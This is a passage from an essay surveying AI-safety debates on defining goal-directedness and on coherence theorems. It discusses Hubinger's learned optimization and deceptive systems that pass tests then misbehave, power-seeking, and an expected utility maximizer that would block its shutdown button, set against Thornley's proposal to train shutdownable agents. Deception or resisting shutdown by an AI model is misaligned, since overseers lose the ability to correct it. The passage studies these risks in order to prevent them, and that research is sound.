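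A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also meets this condition, for the same reason as Bedau's pendulum. Flint accepted this and counted goal-directed agents as only one kind of optimizing system. He distinguished the kinds further by questions such as whether the part that optimizes can be separated from the thing it changes, and how easily the system could be given a different target. The first question is related to Nagel's condition, because in a ball or a pendulum nothing independent of the disturbance corrects it. The older philosophical literature contains the objection that such conditions include balls and pendulums, along with several replies, but Flint's account didn't depend on excluding them.

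Richard Ngo took a different approach in the part of "AGI safety from first principles" (2020) that deals with goals and agency. He listed six traits, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

- Self-awareness: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behavior affects the world.
- Planning: it considers a wide range of possible plans, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it chooses among plans by the value of their outcomes.
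- Scale: its choices take account of effects that are far away or far in the future.
- Coherence: its parts work together to carry out the single plan it judges best.
- Flexibility: it adapts its plans when circumstances change.

He also proposed that an agent's goals are about whatever concepts it has, which may concern its own thoughts or rules of conduct as well as outcomes in the outside world. This account can describe a guest like Sen's, who cares about politeness as well as apples. But nobody has a reliable way to find a system's concepts, so it is hard to check what its goals are.

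Ngo's list describes something much closer to a human planner than to a thermostat. Bratman's theory also includes planning and flexibility, but his agents stop considering alternatives once they settle on a plan. Ngo's list includes no such commitment, although an agent that considers many long plans would need it more than most.

### Kosoy's measure

Kosoy proposed a fully formal definition. Write K(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a set of initial beliefs ζ such that every policy π′ with at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

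K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g

D(ζ₀‖ζ) measures how far the beliefs depart from a standard starting point ζ₀, which gives more weight to simple environments. For example, suppose the utility function takes 200 bits to describe and D(ζ₀‖ζ) is 100 bits. If every policy that does as well as π takes at least 1,300 bits to describe, then π has goal-directed intelligence of at least 1,000.

Since π does as well as itself, g can never be more than K(π). The twitching robot's policy takes very few bits to describe, so its g is close to zero at best under any utility function. A random policy may take many bits to describe, but a utility function that singles it out takes about as many, so g is still small.

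Kosoy also showed that if two policies have the same goal, the one with the higher score gets more utility. Suppose π₁ scores g₁ and π₂ scores less, and let C = K(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ). Because π₂ scores less than g₁, some policy π does at least as well as π₂ and has a complexity below g₁ + C. But every policy that does at least as well as π₁ has a complexity of at least g₁ + C. So π does worse than π₁, and since π₂ does no better than π, it also does worse than π₁.

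This definition has no close precedent in the philosophical work on goals. It solves the problem of the lectern without relying on anyone's judgment of which predictions are useful. It doesn't solve Block's problem, because it scores a policy and not the program that carries it out. Two programs that make the same noughts-and-crosses moves on the same boards get the same score. The definition is also impractical, since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

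### The five tests of 2021

In 2021 Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman posted a literature review of goal-directedness to the AI Alignment Forum. They looked for ideas that recurred across AI safety, philosophy and psychology, and turned them into five tests for a definition. They did not endorse every idea behind the tests, but thought a good definition should pass each test or explain why it doesn't.

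| Test | What it requires | Earlier discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Not every utility function counts as a goal | Dennett's lectern |
| Explainability | The more goal-directed a system is, the better goals predict it compared with its mechanism | The intentional stance |
| Generalization | It adapts when its environment changes | Persistence and plasticity |
| Far-sightedness | More goal-directed systems have longer-term goals | No close precedent |
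| Competence | It needs only a little ability to succeed, but should be efficient | Goals that are missing or missed |

The idea that goal-directedness requires far-sightedness came almost entirely from writers on AI risk. They worry about systems that acquire resources or deceive people now to achieve something later, and a system whose goals extend only to the next minute has little reason to do either. Outside that field, a cat that wants the mouse in front of it has a goal just as a person does. It would have been clearer to say that far-sightedness makes a goal-directed system more dangerous than to include it in the definition.

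On competence, the review separated how often a system can reach its goal from how efficiently it moves towards it. A poor chess player still wants to win, so a system needs only enough success for its goal to show. Shimi had made a similar point in 2020, when he proposed comparing a system's policy with the policies a standard learning program would reach if rewarded for a particular goal, given varying amounts of training. A system close to one of the poorly trained policies would count as pursuing the goal badly. Shah agreed that a system doesn't have to be fully competent, but objected that such programs are terrible at generalizing, which he considered central. Under Shimi's proposal, the torpedo without fuel does have a goal, because the torpedo resembles something that would reach the target with more resources. The proposal is therefore one possible answer to the question of which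 other circumstances count.

The review tested four proposals: the intentional stance, its formal version in terms of expected utility, Ngo's list and Kosoy's measure. It considered the formal version and Kosoy's measure the most promising. Its main criticism of Dennett's intentional stance was that "better explained" is undefined. People also take the stance too easily. For example, some users of ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that rephrased what they typed, became attached to it. But the review also cited a study in which participants slightly preferred mechanical explanations of a humanoid robot's actions.

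The review does not mention Anscombe, Davidson, Frankfurt or Bratman. It refers philosophical readers to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entries on agency and moral motivation, and notes that the standard view relies on intentional action and acting for a reason, but it does not derive a test from this. Its most direct treatment of the difference between acting and merely moving comes from a paper by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, who drew on the literature on agency for a definition useful in several fields. They held that an agent must regulate its own interactions with its environment according to some norm, and excluded a person with involuntary tremors because a tremor can't succeed or fail at anything. They also excluded systems that only follow norms imposed from outside, which would rule out most AI systems as their designers describe them.

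The review described Ngo's requirement of self-awareness as surprising and found it in no other source. Anscombe had required intentional agents to know what they are doing without observing it, but that is different from self-awareness in Ngo's sense, which is understanding that one is part of the world. The cybernetic account reached the forum only after the review had set out its tests, when a commenter looking for other ways to think about goals found the 1943 paper and summarized it under the review.

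### Behavior and mechanism

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a response to the review, Mark Xu objected that most of the discussion had been about behavior. Xu drew an analogy with two kinds of simple computing machine. In a deterministic machine, the current state and the next input determine the next state, whereas a nondeterministic machine may have several possible next states. For every nondeterministic machine, there is a deterministic one that gives the same answers, so you can't tell from the answers alone which kind you have. The deterministic machine may need as many as 1,024 states to match a nondeterministic one with 10. You can only say that one kind would be a simpler explanation of the answers, and that explanation may be wrong.

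In the same way, a system is behaviorally goal-directed if goals help predict what it does, and mechanistically goal-directed if you can separate its internal workings into a goal and a process that pursues it. Xu adapted the review's tests to the mechanistic sense and left out far-sightedness, because the difference between near-sighted and far-sighted systems may be a single number. If a system multiplies the value of an outcome by 0.9 for each step of delay, an outcome 100 steps away keeps less than 0.003% of its value. If the number is 0.999, it keeps about 90%.

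A maze-solving program can be behaviorally goal-directed whether it searches through possible routes or follows a good set of rules of thumb, but only the searching program is mechanistically goal-directed. Xu conjectured that a behaviorally goal-directed system will also be mechanistically goal-directed if its goals are complicated enough and its environments varied enough, but left open how much a large collection of rules of thumb could achieve. This question is the empirical side of the dispute between Block and Dennett. Dennett also expected to find suitable internal states in any system whose behavior can be predicted from the intentional stance, though he didn't expect them to divide neatly into a goal and a process that pursues it.

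Rosenblueth and colleagues had already distinguished the study of behavior from the study of internal organization, and Block had argued that internal organization matters. Xu had a new reason to care about the distinction, because Evan Hubinger and colleagues had argued in "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) that training might produce a system that internally searches for ways to achieve an objective other than the one its designers trained it on. Such a system could behave well in every test and badly afterwards, so it would be useful to find its objective by examining its internals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) has since questioned the assumptions behind both the behavioral and the mechanistic approaches.

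### Ordinary cases or the danger itself

The review also started an argument about method. Shimi wanted to begin with what people ordinarily mean by having a goal, make it precise, and then check whether the arguments about AI risk hold under that definition. He called the alternative a backward approach, because it begins with the danger and looks for the property responsible. Ngo defended the backward approach. He proposed to begin with the kind of AI that would be dangerous in a way that intuitively involves agency, and identify the thinking it would need, such as making long-term plans. The next step would be to find out which training would avoid the traits that add much to the danger but little to the system's abilities.

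Several people shared Ngo's preference. One commenter wanted a definition on which the usual arguments about risk make sense, and thought that if nobody could find one, the arguments were wrong. Shah said he would choose whichever definition made the argument for AI risk work best. Shimi replied that it would be extremely hard to prove that no definition makes the arguments work. He was betting that if they failed for the ordinary concept, they would probably fail in general.

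Ngo also distinguished between definitions used to predict what an existing system will do, based on its past behavior, and definitions used to predict what a system will be like, based on how people train it. He thought the second kind was more useful because the systems people worry about did not exist yet, a deceptive system's past behavior would be misleading, and anyone who built a dangerous system would need to know which part of its training to change. Philosophers of action did not need this distinction because nobody trains human beings from scratch and then decides whether to deploy them.

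Philosophers had argued about the choice of method, however. Rudolf Carnap recommended replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one that is similar enough to it and more fruitful for science. In 1963 P. F. Strawson objected that this changes the subject, because learning a different concept doesn't help someone who is puzzled by the everyday one. Ngo thought looking for a fundamental definition of agency was bad philosophy, since there is no such definition of tables or democracy either. He pointed to philosophers who had begun to call the deliberate improvement of concepts "conceptual engineering". Shimi was persuaded that his division into forward and backward approaches did not hold up, though he still thought it more efficient to find the core idea first and then adapt it.

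Strawson's objection applies to the backward approach. If "goal-directed" means having whatever properties lead a system to seek power, then goal-directed AI seeks power by definition. The claim that people will build such systems then needs evidence, and examples of ordinary goal-seeking, such as driving to work, no longer support it. Shimi's approach keeps these examples, but its definition may include mice and thermostats. Knowing the earlier debate would have made this trade-off clear from the start, but it would not have saved much time, since Ngo and Shimi worked out most of it in a single exchange.

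### "Discovering Agents"

Zachary Kenton and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, gave a causal definition of agents in "Discovering Agents" (2022). Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. In their example, a mouse goes left or right to look for cheese on a floor that may be icy. If the ice made the mouse slide the opposite way from the one it chose, a mouse that wanted the cheese would learn to choose the other direction. A stone is not an agent under this definition because it would fall the same way whatever the effects of its fall.

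Kenton and colleagues represented this with two kinds of variable. One describes what happens, such as which way the mouse goes and whether it gets the cheese. The other describes the mechanisms behind these events, such as how slippery the floor is, where the cheese tends to be and what policy the mouse follows. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and records which of the others respond. If the mouse's policy responds to a change in the floor, and does so only because the floor affects whether it gets cheese, then its movement is a decision and the cheese is its goal. The paper gives an algorithm that recovers this structure from the results of these interventions.

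The philosopher Larry Wright had proposed a similar definition in *Teleological Explanations* (1976). He held that a creature does something for the sake of a goal if the behavior tends to bring about the goal and the creature does it because of that tendency. Kenton and colleagues tested for this causal link by changing what the behavior tends to bring about. Wright wanted to explain what teleological statements mean, so he didn't need an algorithm and had none. Turning this kind of definition into a procedure that can find agents in data was new.

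The word "would" in the causal definition is ambiguous. A trained network with fixed weights may keep choosing left after someone reverses the effect of its actions, though it would have learned to choose right if the reversal had come before training. It counts as an agent if the system includes the process that produced it, and perhaps not otherwise. Even for a thermostat, the designer would have changed the wiring if the switch had turned the heating off instead of on.

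### What the philosophy of action would have changed

Frankfurt's idea of guidance would have changed the tests for generalization. In his example, a driver coasts downhill, ready to brake if necessary. A record of the descent cannot show whether the driver is ready to brake or has fainted. The method in "Agents and Devices" works from a recorded path, so it would give the same score in both cases. Telling them apart requires putting something in the road. "Discovering Agents", published four years later, does the equivalent.

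Frankfurt also asked who or what provides the guidance. Many AI systems consist of a trained model inside a program that checks its results and makes it try again after a failure. The whole system persists, and so passes the test, even if the model itself has no tendency to persist. The review noted that a group can be more goal-directed than its members, but none of its tests identifies which part of a system pursues the goal. This matters for judging whether a model would be dangerous in a different program.

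The explainability test needs revision in light of Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it. Larry's trip to the barber fits his wish for a haircut and his wish for a cream soda equally well. If both goals predict everything he has done so far, a test based on prediction can't show which one he acted on, and Bayes' rule would leave their relative probabilities unchanged. An AI system that gives helpful answers may likewise aim to help people or to win their approval. The difference shows only when the two aims conflict, such as when an honest answer would annoy someone. Testers need to create such conflicts, as the asparagus example suggests, rather than infer a system's goal from ordinary use.

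Bratman's distinction between goals and intentions bears on the review's claim that efficiency should increase with goal-directedness. The robot Rosie did better over the day by ignoring a slightly better spare part, but an observer who judged each choice separately would think this sensible policy made it less goal-directed. The review could have avoided this by measuring efficiency over a whole period and including the time and computation spent deliberating. The strategic bomber is a harder case for anyone who infers goals from outcomes. The children die every time he succeeds, so a utility function that values their deaths fits his record as well as one that values destroying the factory, and the two make different predictions only if the school moves.

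All three points favor defining goal-directedness by what a system would do if someone intervened. None of them depends on solving the problem of deviant causal chains or agreeing on a definition of intention.

### Convergence's use of the literature

In 2024 Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies scenarios for advanced AI, published a post that drew on the philosophy of action. It began with Joseph Carlsmith's argument that advanced AI systems would make plans and might seek power over people in carrying them out. Carlsmith had warned that unclear ideas about agency were one of the most likely ways such arguments could mislead. The post therefore reviewed Davidson's theory, Bratman's objection to it, deviant causal chains, Dennett's work, and the literature on whether groups such as companies are agents.

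Its most useful result concerned realism and instrumentalism about agency. Realists think that you can discover an agent by finding the right internal structures, while instrumentalists think that only successful prediction counts. If instrumentalists were entirely right, nobody could know whether a system was an agent before observing its behavior, and engineers could not deliberately design agents or avoid doing so. The post argued that engineers evidently can design agents, but accepted as plausible the weaker claim that nobody can be sure in advance that a system will *not* be an agent. If so, inspecting an AI system's design is not enough to show that it has no goals.

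The argument for realism was weaker than it looked. The post suggested that engineers can treat the reward in reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behavior earns reward, as filling the role of a desire. But as Hubinger and colleagues had argued, a trained system may end up with a different objective from the one its designers rewarded, so engineers who know the reward do not necessarily know the system's objective.

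The post borrowed Bratman's suggestion that an AI system might model the world and rank outcomes without being an agent, because it never forms intentions, but made little use of this afterwards. Like Christian List and Philip Pettit, who work on group agency, it preferred whichever theory is most useful for predicting and controlling a system. On that basis it set deviant causal chains aside, reasoning that if agency is a source of risk, it is safer to ascribe it too widely than too narrowly. It then divided possible futures into four types, according to whether people should expect agency and power-seeking from advanced AI by default.

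Setting deviant chains aside makes sense for counting risks, since the man on the rope falls whether or not the climber let go on purpose, but it makes less sense for predicting and controlling a system. A climber who let go on purpose would try again if the rope caught on a rock, and to stop him you would have to change his mind or restrain him. If he let go because of nerves, a better glove might be enough to keep it from happening again.

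## Academic philosophers in the dispute over coherence theorems, from 2023

In February 2023 Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, posted *There are no coherence theorems* as part of a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety. He checked the theorems that forum writers cited and found that none proved what the writers claimed. The post drew well over a hundred comments and several further posts, which give some direct evidence of what a trained philosopher could add to the forum's debates.

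Thornley set out the coherence argument as two premises. The first premise is that there are theorems proving that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it acts as an expected utility maximizer. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The second premise is that sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies. Together, the premises imply that such an AI will act as an expected utility maximizer. In 2018 Shah had accepted that such theorems exist but denied that they imply that an AI will have goals, whereas Thornley denied that they exist.

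### What the cited theorems prove

Forum writers had cited six results.

| Result | What it proves | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy the four axioms | It is not about dominated strategies |
| Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey | Similar results from other axioms, without taking probabilities as given | They are not about dominated strategies |
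| Dutch books | An agent will take bets that guarantee a loss exactly when its degrees of belief break the rules of probability, or it updates them wrongly | They restrict beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | It restricts beliefs, not preferences |
| The complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities, none of them zero | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

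The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated choices. Suppose that taking an umbrella is worth 5 to you whatever the weather, while leaving it at home is worth 8 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. Neither choice dominates the other. Taking the umbrella maximizes expected utility if the probability of rain is above 3/8, and leaving it does if the probability is below 3/8. Taking a leaking umbrella, worth 4 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, is dominated, and no probability of rain makes it the best choice. But this calculation requires a number for each outcome, and an agent with incomplete preferences has no such numbers.

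Money pumps don't show that agents must maximize expected utility either, because Gustafsson's whole argument depends on completeness. He mentions in a footnote that his pumps for the other three axioms assume it. An agent with incomplete preferences can't be an expected utility maximizer, and those pumps give it no reason to satisfy the other axioms.

Thornley traced the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility from an agent's lack of "vulnerabilities". Omohundro left out completeness and confused transitivity with the absence of cycles. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has no preference between A and C, violates transitivity without having cyclic preferences.

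### Indifference and preferential gaps

If preferences are just dispositions to choose, an agent that sometimes takes X and sometimes Y seems to be indifferent, and completeness needs no defense. Thornley replied that there are two ways to have no preference, and that a small improvement to one option distinguishes them. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one makes you prefer it. But if you must choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and prefer neither, adding a dollar to the egg may well leave you still undecided. In that case you have what Thornley called a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

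Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Joseph Raz used it in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). In his example, someone may judge neither a legal career nor a musical one better, and still judge neither better after the legal career improves slightly. Ruth Chang discussed the argument in 1997 and later proposed that such options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Broome suspected that it is only vague which option is better. The three disagree about what makes things valuable, but Thornley needed only the claim that an agent's preferences could follow this pattern.

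Economists had questioned the completeness axiom even earlier. In 1962 Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory, hard to accept even as an ideal of rationality. He showed that an agent with incomplete preferences can still have a utility function that agrees with every preference it does have, although the function also ranks options between which the agent has no preference. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that, given independence and a form of continuity, a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences exactly. The agent finds X at least as good as Y if and only if every function in the set gives X at least as high an expected utility.

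### The money pump and the rule that blocks it

Chang described a money pump for completeness in 1997, and Gustafsson took it up in 2022. Let A be the egg, B the album, and A− the egg with a dollar less. The agent prefers A to A−, but has no preference between A and B or between A− and B. It owns the egg and knows that two offers are coming:

1. It may swap the egg for the album. It has no preference, so it may accept.
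2. It may swap the album and a dollar for the egg. Again it has no preference, so it may accept.

If it accepts both, it ends up with A− when it could have kept A. Unlike Gustafsson's repaired pump for transitivity, this one doesn't force the agent to accept, because its preferences also allow it to refuse either offer. Gustafsson's case for completeness therefore also relies on principles of precaution. Roughly, an agent should avoid situations where it might make itself worse off and could not make itself better off. One commenter found this unconvincing, since an agent that can choose well in such a situation doesn't need to avoid it.

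Thornley proposed that the agent never choose an option that is worse, by its own preferences, than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that has traded the egg for the album refuses to trade back if it would end up with the egg and a dollar less. It can keep the album without changing any of its preferences.

He also proved that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it knows what offers are coming. Suppose it turns down A to reach a choice between B and C. Because it looked ahead, at least one of these is not worse than A. If B is worse than A, the rule requires it to choose C. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, which contradicts the fact that at least one of the two is not.

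Thornley's rule conflicts with Gustafsson's assumption that what is rational at each step depends only on what the agent can still reach. Philosophers had long argued over that assumption. Edward McClennen defended agents who stick to earlier plans in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). In a 2001 article, Broome gave a case with the same structure as Thornley's. God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac, and neither obeying nor refusing is better. Abraham sets out, but turning back at the mountain would be worse than refusing at the start, because by then he has damaged Isaac's trust. The question is whether having set out gives him a reason to go on. Bratman, who thinks that people should not abandon their intentions without good cause, has discussed the same example. Thornley's rule is less demanding than Bratman's stability. It allows the agent to give up the album, but not for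 something worse than the egg.

A commenter objected that following the rule leads to bad choices when outcomes involve chance. Suppose you turn down $50 for a valuable lottery ticket, and the ticket loses. If someone then offers you $10, it would be silly to refuse just because $10 is worse than the $50 you turned down. To avoid this, the rule has to compare whole plans made before the draw instead of the prizes that remain after it.

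In "Will AI Avoid Exploitation?" (*Philosophical Studies*, 2023), the philosopher Adam Bales examined the argument that advanced AI will maximize expected utility to avoid being exploited. He too concluded that the argument fails, but he thought that understanding how it fails helps in working out how to model advanced AI.

### Yudkowsky's and Habryka's replies

Yudkowsky commented that Thornley had missed the difference between representation theorems and coherence theorems, and offered to fill in the missing steps. For transitivity, he gave the usual money pump, charging the agent a penny for each swap. For completeness, he said that whenever an agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped him complete a pump, and the agent would have no reason to object. He concluded that these steps, together with the complete class theorem, gave at least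 one coherence theorem. Thornley answered that the penny pump rules out only cyclic preferences, and that an agent following the rule he had proposed would object to some of the swaps.

Yudkowsky then compared Thornley's agent to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences. He asked Thornley for an example of a powerful agent that steers the future, and what it does that is incoherent but not dominated. Thornley said one could treat a rock as indifferent between all options, which would make its preferences complete. He described his agent's preferences again, but said he didn't know what further detail Yudkowsky wanted.

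Another commenter came closer to an example. Suppose an agent collects apples and bananas. It prefers one bundle to another if the bundle has more of one fruit and no fewer of the other. Otherwise it has no preference. Suppose it swaps three apples and one banana for one apple and three bananas. If someone then offers it two apples and one banana, it refuses, because that is worse than what it first had. It might have accepted if it had started with one apple and three bananas. No utility function over bundles fits all of this behavior. The first swap implies that one apple and three bananas are worth at least as much as three apples and one banana, which are worth more than two apples and one banana. Accepting the last offer would imply the opposite. Yet the agent never ends up with less than it could have had. The commenter asked what advantage a utility maximizer would have over it, which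 is a fair question if the danger is supposed to come from agents that outcompete others.

Charlie Steiner objected that Thornley was describing how the agent represents its preferences, not how it behaves. Each swap the fruit collector makes limits what it will accept later, so after enough swaps its preferences will look complete from outside. Another commenter added that decision theory is only about behavior. Thornley replied that an agent paying to trade ice cream flavors in a circle is losing out if it cares about flavors, but perhaps not if it cares about sequences of trades, so we can't predict from its behavior alone that it will change. This is the problem of Maurice's holidays, and it affects Steiner's objection too. The collector's choices do fit a utility function if bundles with different histories count as different outcomes, but then any behavior fits some utility function.

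Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected mainly to the title. He compared it to a post called "There are no voting impossibility theorems" that defined the phrase so narrowly that nothing satisfied it, and then accused everyone who had used the phrase of an error. He thought that few of the writers Thornley quoted held the strong view Thornley attributed to them. Several had said only that an agent would lose out in some situations, which might never arise. Habryka found the completeness axiom reasonable and asked for a concrete case of an intelligent, powerful and economically useful system that lacked it. Thornley replied that he was working on one.

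### Whether agents would complete their own preferences

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had already defended incomplete preferences in *Why Subagents?* (2019). His example was an agent that won't trade anchovy pizza for mushroom, or mushroom for anchovy. No utility function over toppings describes its preferences, but he saw nothing wrong with them. He suggested treating such an agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over every trade. The committee resembles the set of utility functions that Dubra and colleagues had used, with one subagent for each function.

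In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell, Wentworth withdrew this defense and credited Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with changing his mind. In a simplified case, a committee of two has a plain anchovy pizza, and both members would rather have anchovy with extra cheese. The only way to get it is to swap the plain anchovy for mushroom and then the mushroom for anchovy with cheese. One member likes mushroom least and vetoes the first swap, so they keep the plain anchovy, which is a dominated result. Both would gain from a contract to make both swaps. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete them, and that an agent with a non-dominated strategy is maximizing utility.

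Thornley replied in the comments that *Why Not Subagents?* covers only one way of deciding, a "myopic veto rule" under which the agent judges each trade on its own. An agent that looked ahead would see that the two swaps lead to a pizza it prefers, and would make both. It would still have no preference between mushroom and anchovy.

A standard result about weighted averages helps explain why they disagreed. If the agent makes a single plan for everything it will ever face, and may randomize, then any plan that no other plan dominates maximizes some weighted average of the members' utilities, such as three parts of one to one part of the other. Someone watching it carry out such a plan could therefore describe it as a utility maximizer, much as Wentworth and Lorell said. But the agent's preferences don't determine the weights, so another agent with the same preferences might choose a different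 plan. An agent that deals with one situation at a time could also use different weights in each, though it might then miss a combination of choices that every member would have preferred. How far Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion applies to a real system depends on how much of its future it plans at once.

Later in 2023 Sami Petersen formalized Thornley's position in "Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences". His rule compares whole plans, and the agent follows only a plan that is not worse than any other available at the start. This also deals with the losing lottery ticket, since taking the $10 was part of the best plan. Petersen proved that an agent following the rule never does predictably worse by its own preferences, however long or complicated the series of choices. He also found only limited trammelling, his term for earlier choices gradually forcing the agent to behave as if its preferences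 were complete. Wentworth doubted that a tree of possible choices is a good model of a real agent's environment. Petersen's proof doesn't resolve that doubt, because it only covers such trees.

### Wentworth and Lorell's toy theorem

Wentworth and Lorell supplied a theorem of their own in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). Their agent moves between states in a world without chance. Its policy determines its next move from the time and its current state, and only the state at the final time T has any value. The value of being in state S at an earlier time t is then the best value still reachable from there:

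V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1), over all states S′ reachable from S in one step

They proved that some policies are optimal only if all final states have the same value, in which case nothing the agent does matters.

Suppose a robot can move between a kitchen, a hall and a bedroom, reaching any room in one step, and its policy is to stay where it is. In the kitchen it chooses the kitchen over the hall, so for the policy to be optimal, the kitchen must be worth at least as much as the hall. In the hall it chooses the hall over the kitchen, so the two must be equally valuable. The same reasoning applies to the bedroom. The general proof uses pairs of states between which the policy chooses inconsistently. Following the policy from each state in a pair leads to a final state, and the two final states must have equal value. If these equalities connect every final state, they must all have the same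 value. If not, the policy is optimal for some values that are not all equal.

The theorem assumes no rewards before the end, so it avoids Shah's construction, which relies on rewards at every step. Wentworth and Lorell noted that Shah had known his construction was misleading on its own and had used it to make a different point. For them, coherence is about whether a system maximizes utility over some specific thing, such as the state of the world at a distant time. Most earlier forum posts were less clear about what an agent's utility function has to be defined over. A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* accepted that an agent with such a goal seems more dangerous, but asked why anyone should think a superintelligence would be one.

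The theorem does not rely on trades or money pumps, so the objection that nobody will try to exploit a real AI does not apply to it. It also extends to policies that are only approximately optimal. But the proof fails if the agent is uncertain what state it is in, as any real system is.

The theorem doesn't settle the dispute about completeness either. The robot that stays put behaves just like Wentworth's agent with the pizza. If it has a preferential gap between each pair of rooms, it never passes up a room it prefers, so it loses nothing by its own preferences. The theorem shows that only a ranking that puts all the rooms level explains its policy, but Thornley already accepted that an agent with incomplete preferences doesn't fit a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell replied to this kind of point in advance by saying that coherence is about revealed preferences, those an agent shows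 by its choices, and applies whatever other preferences the agent may have. The fruit collector is a test of that reply, because its choices depend on what it has turned down, while a policy in the theorem depends only on the current state. If the state includes the record of past offers, the same bundle with different histories counts as different final states, and the theorem rules out much less.

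### Agents that do not resist shutdown

Thornley had a practical reason to care about completeness. In 2015 Soares, Yudkowsky and colleagues had tried and failed to find a utility function that would make an agent useful and also willing to let people switch it off. Thornley thought they had failed because they considered only complete preferences. An agent with complete preferences must prefer the longer of two runs, prefer the shorter, or be exactly indifferent between them. If it prefers the longer run, it has a reason to resist shutdown, and if it prefers the shorter, it has a reason to seek shutdown. Exact indifference would avoid both problems, but even a slight improvement to one run would make the agent prefer that run.

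In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley proposed training agents to have incomplete preferences. Such an agent has preferences between runs of the same length, but none between runs of different lengths. It might be able to block its shutdown button by giving up 1 unit of whatever it values.

| | Value if shut down early | Value if it keeps running | Chance it keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
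| Leaves the button alone | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| Blocks the button | 9 | 19 | 90% |

An expected utility maximizer blocks the button, because blocking yields 0.1 · 9 + 0.9 · 19 = 18 and leaving it alone yields 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 20 = 15. Thornley's agent compares short runs only with short runs and long runs only with long runs. Blocking is worse in both comparisons, and the agent gives no weight to the higher chance of a long run, so it leaves the button alone. If blocking didn't lower the utility of either run, the comparison would give the agent no reason to prefer either option.

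In "Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice" (2024), Thornley and colleagues tested a method for training agents to have a preferential gap between runs of different lengths. Their agents collected coins in small grid worlds and could delay shutdown by pressing a button. Each time an agent repeated a run length, the training reduced the reward for choosing that length again. In a simplified version, where each repetition cuts the reward by a tenth, an agent that chooses the long run four times earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.439, while one that chooses each length twice earns 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 3.8. The agents learned to vary the length of their runs at random while still collecting coins effectively within each length. They kept doing so when one length offered more coins than the other, which is better evidence of a preferential gap than random choice alone, because an indifferent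 agent might also choose at random.

In a 2025 paper, Thornley proved that if an agent has preferences only between runs of the same length and satisfies some further conditions, it maximizes expected utility while ignoring how probable each length is. His alternative to an expected utility maximizer therefore uses most of the same theory. By 2026, he and his collaborators had applied the training method to larger reinforcement-learning agents and to language models, and reported that the pattern held in settings that were not used in training. These tests were artificial, and the systems had few ways to resist shutdown and little incentive to find one.

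### What the participants conceded

Shah agreed that on Thornley's definition there are no coherence theorems, though he called the definition "pretty weird". He offered a small theorem of his own, that an agent nobody can money-pump has no cycles among the swaps it will pay for. Thornley accepted that this was a theorem but pointed out that it falls well short of showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. Shah also said he had already made the substantive point in his 2018 post, where he argued that nothing forces an agent to have preferences at all. By the end they agreed on the facts and disagreed only about whether earlier writers had made a serious error.

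Thornley conceded several points too. One commenter described an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. It pays a dollar to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, then accepts C and a dollar in return for A. It ends up with C again, a dollar poorer, and Thornley's rule doesn't prevent this, because C with a dollar is not worse than the C it gave up. He called this a nice point, but said it works only against indifference, not against a preferential gap between A and C. He also accepted a commenter's summary that, to avoid dominated strategies, agents need either complete preferences or both foresight and a rule like his.

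Thornley granted that people who built the most powerful agent they could, without much understanding of it, might well end up with something close to an expected utility maximizer. He mainly argued against the idea that if they built a powerful agent of another kind, coherence would later turn it into a maximizer. His claim is narrower than his title suggests, but it is the one that matters for his shutdown proposal.

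Habryka later wrote that arguing against completeness was "a pretty good thing to do" and that Thornley's post made a decent contribution to it, but he still objected to the accusation of error. Neither side persuaded the forum as a whole. In LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Coherence Arguments*, Thornley's post and the Yudkowsky essay it criticizes have the same score, 158 points.

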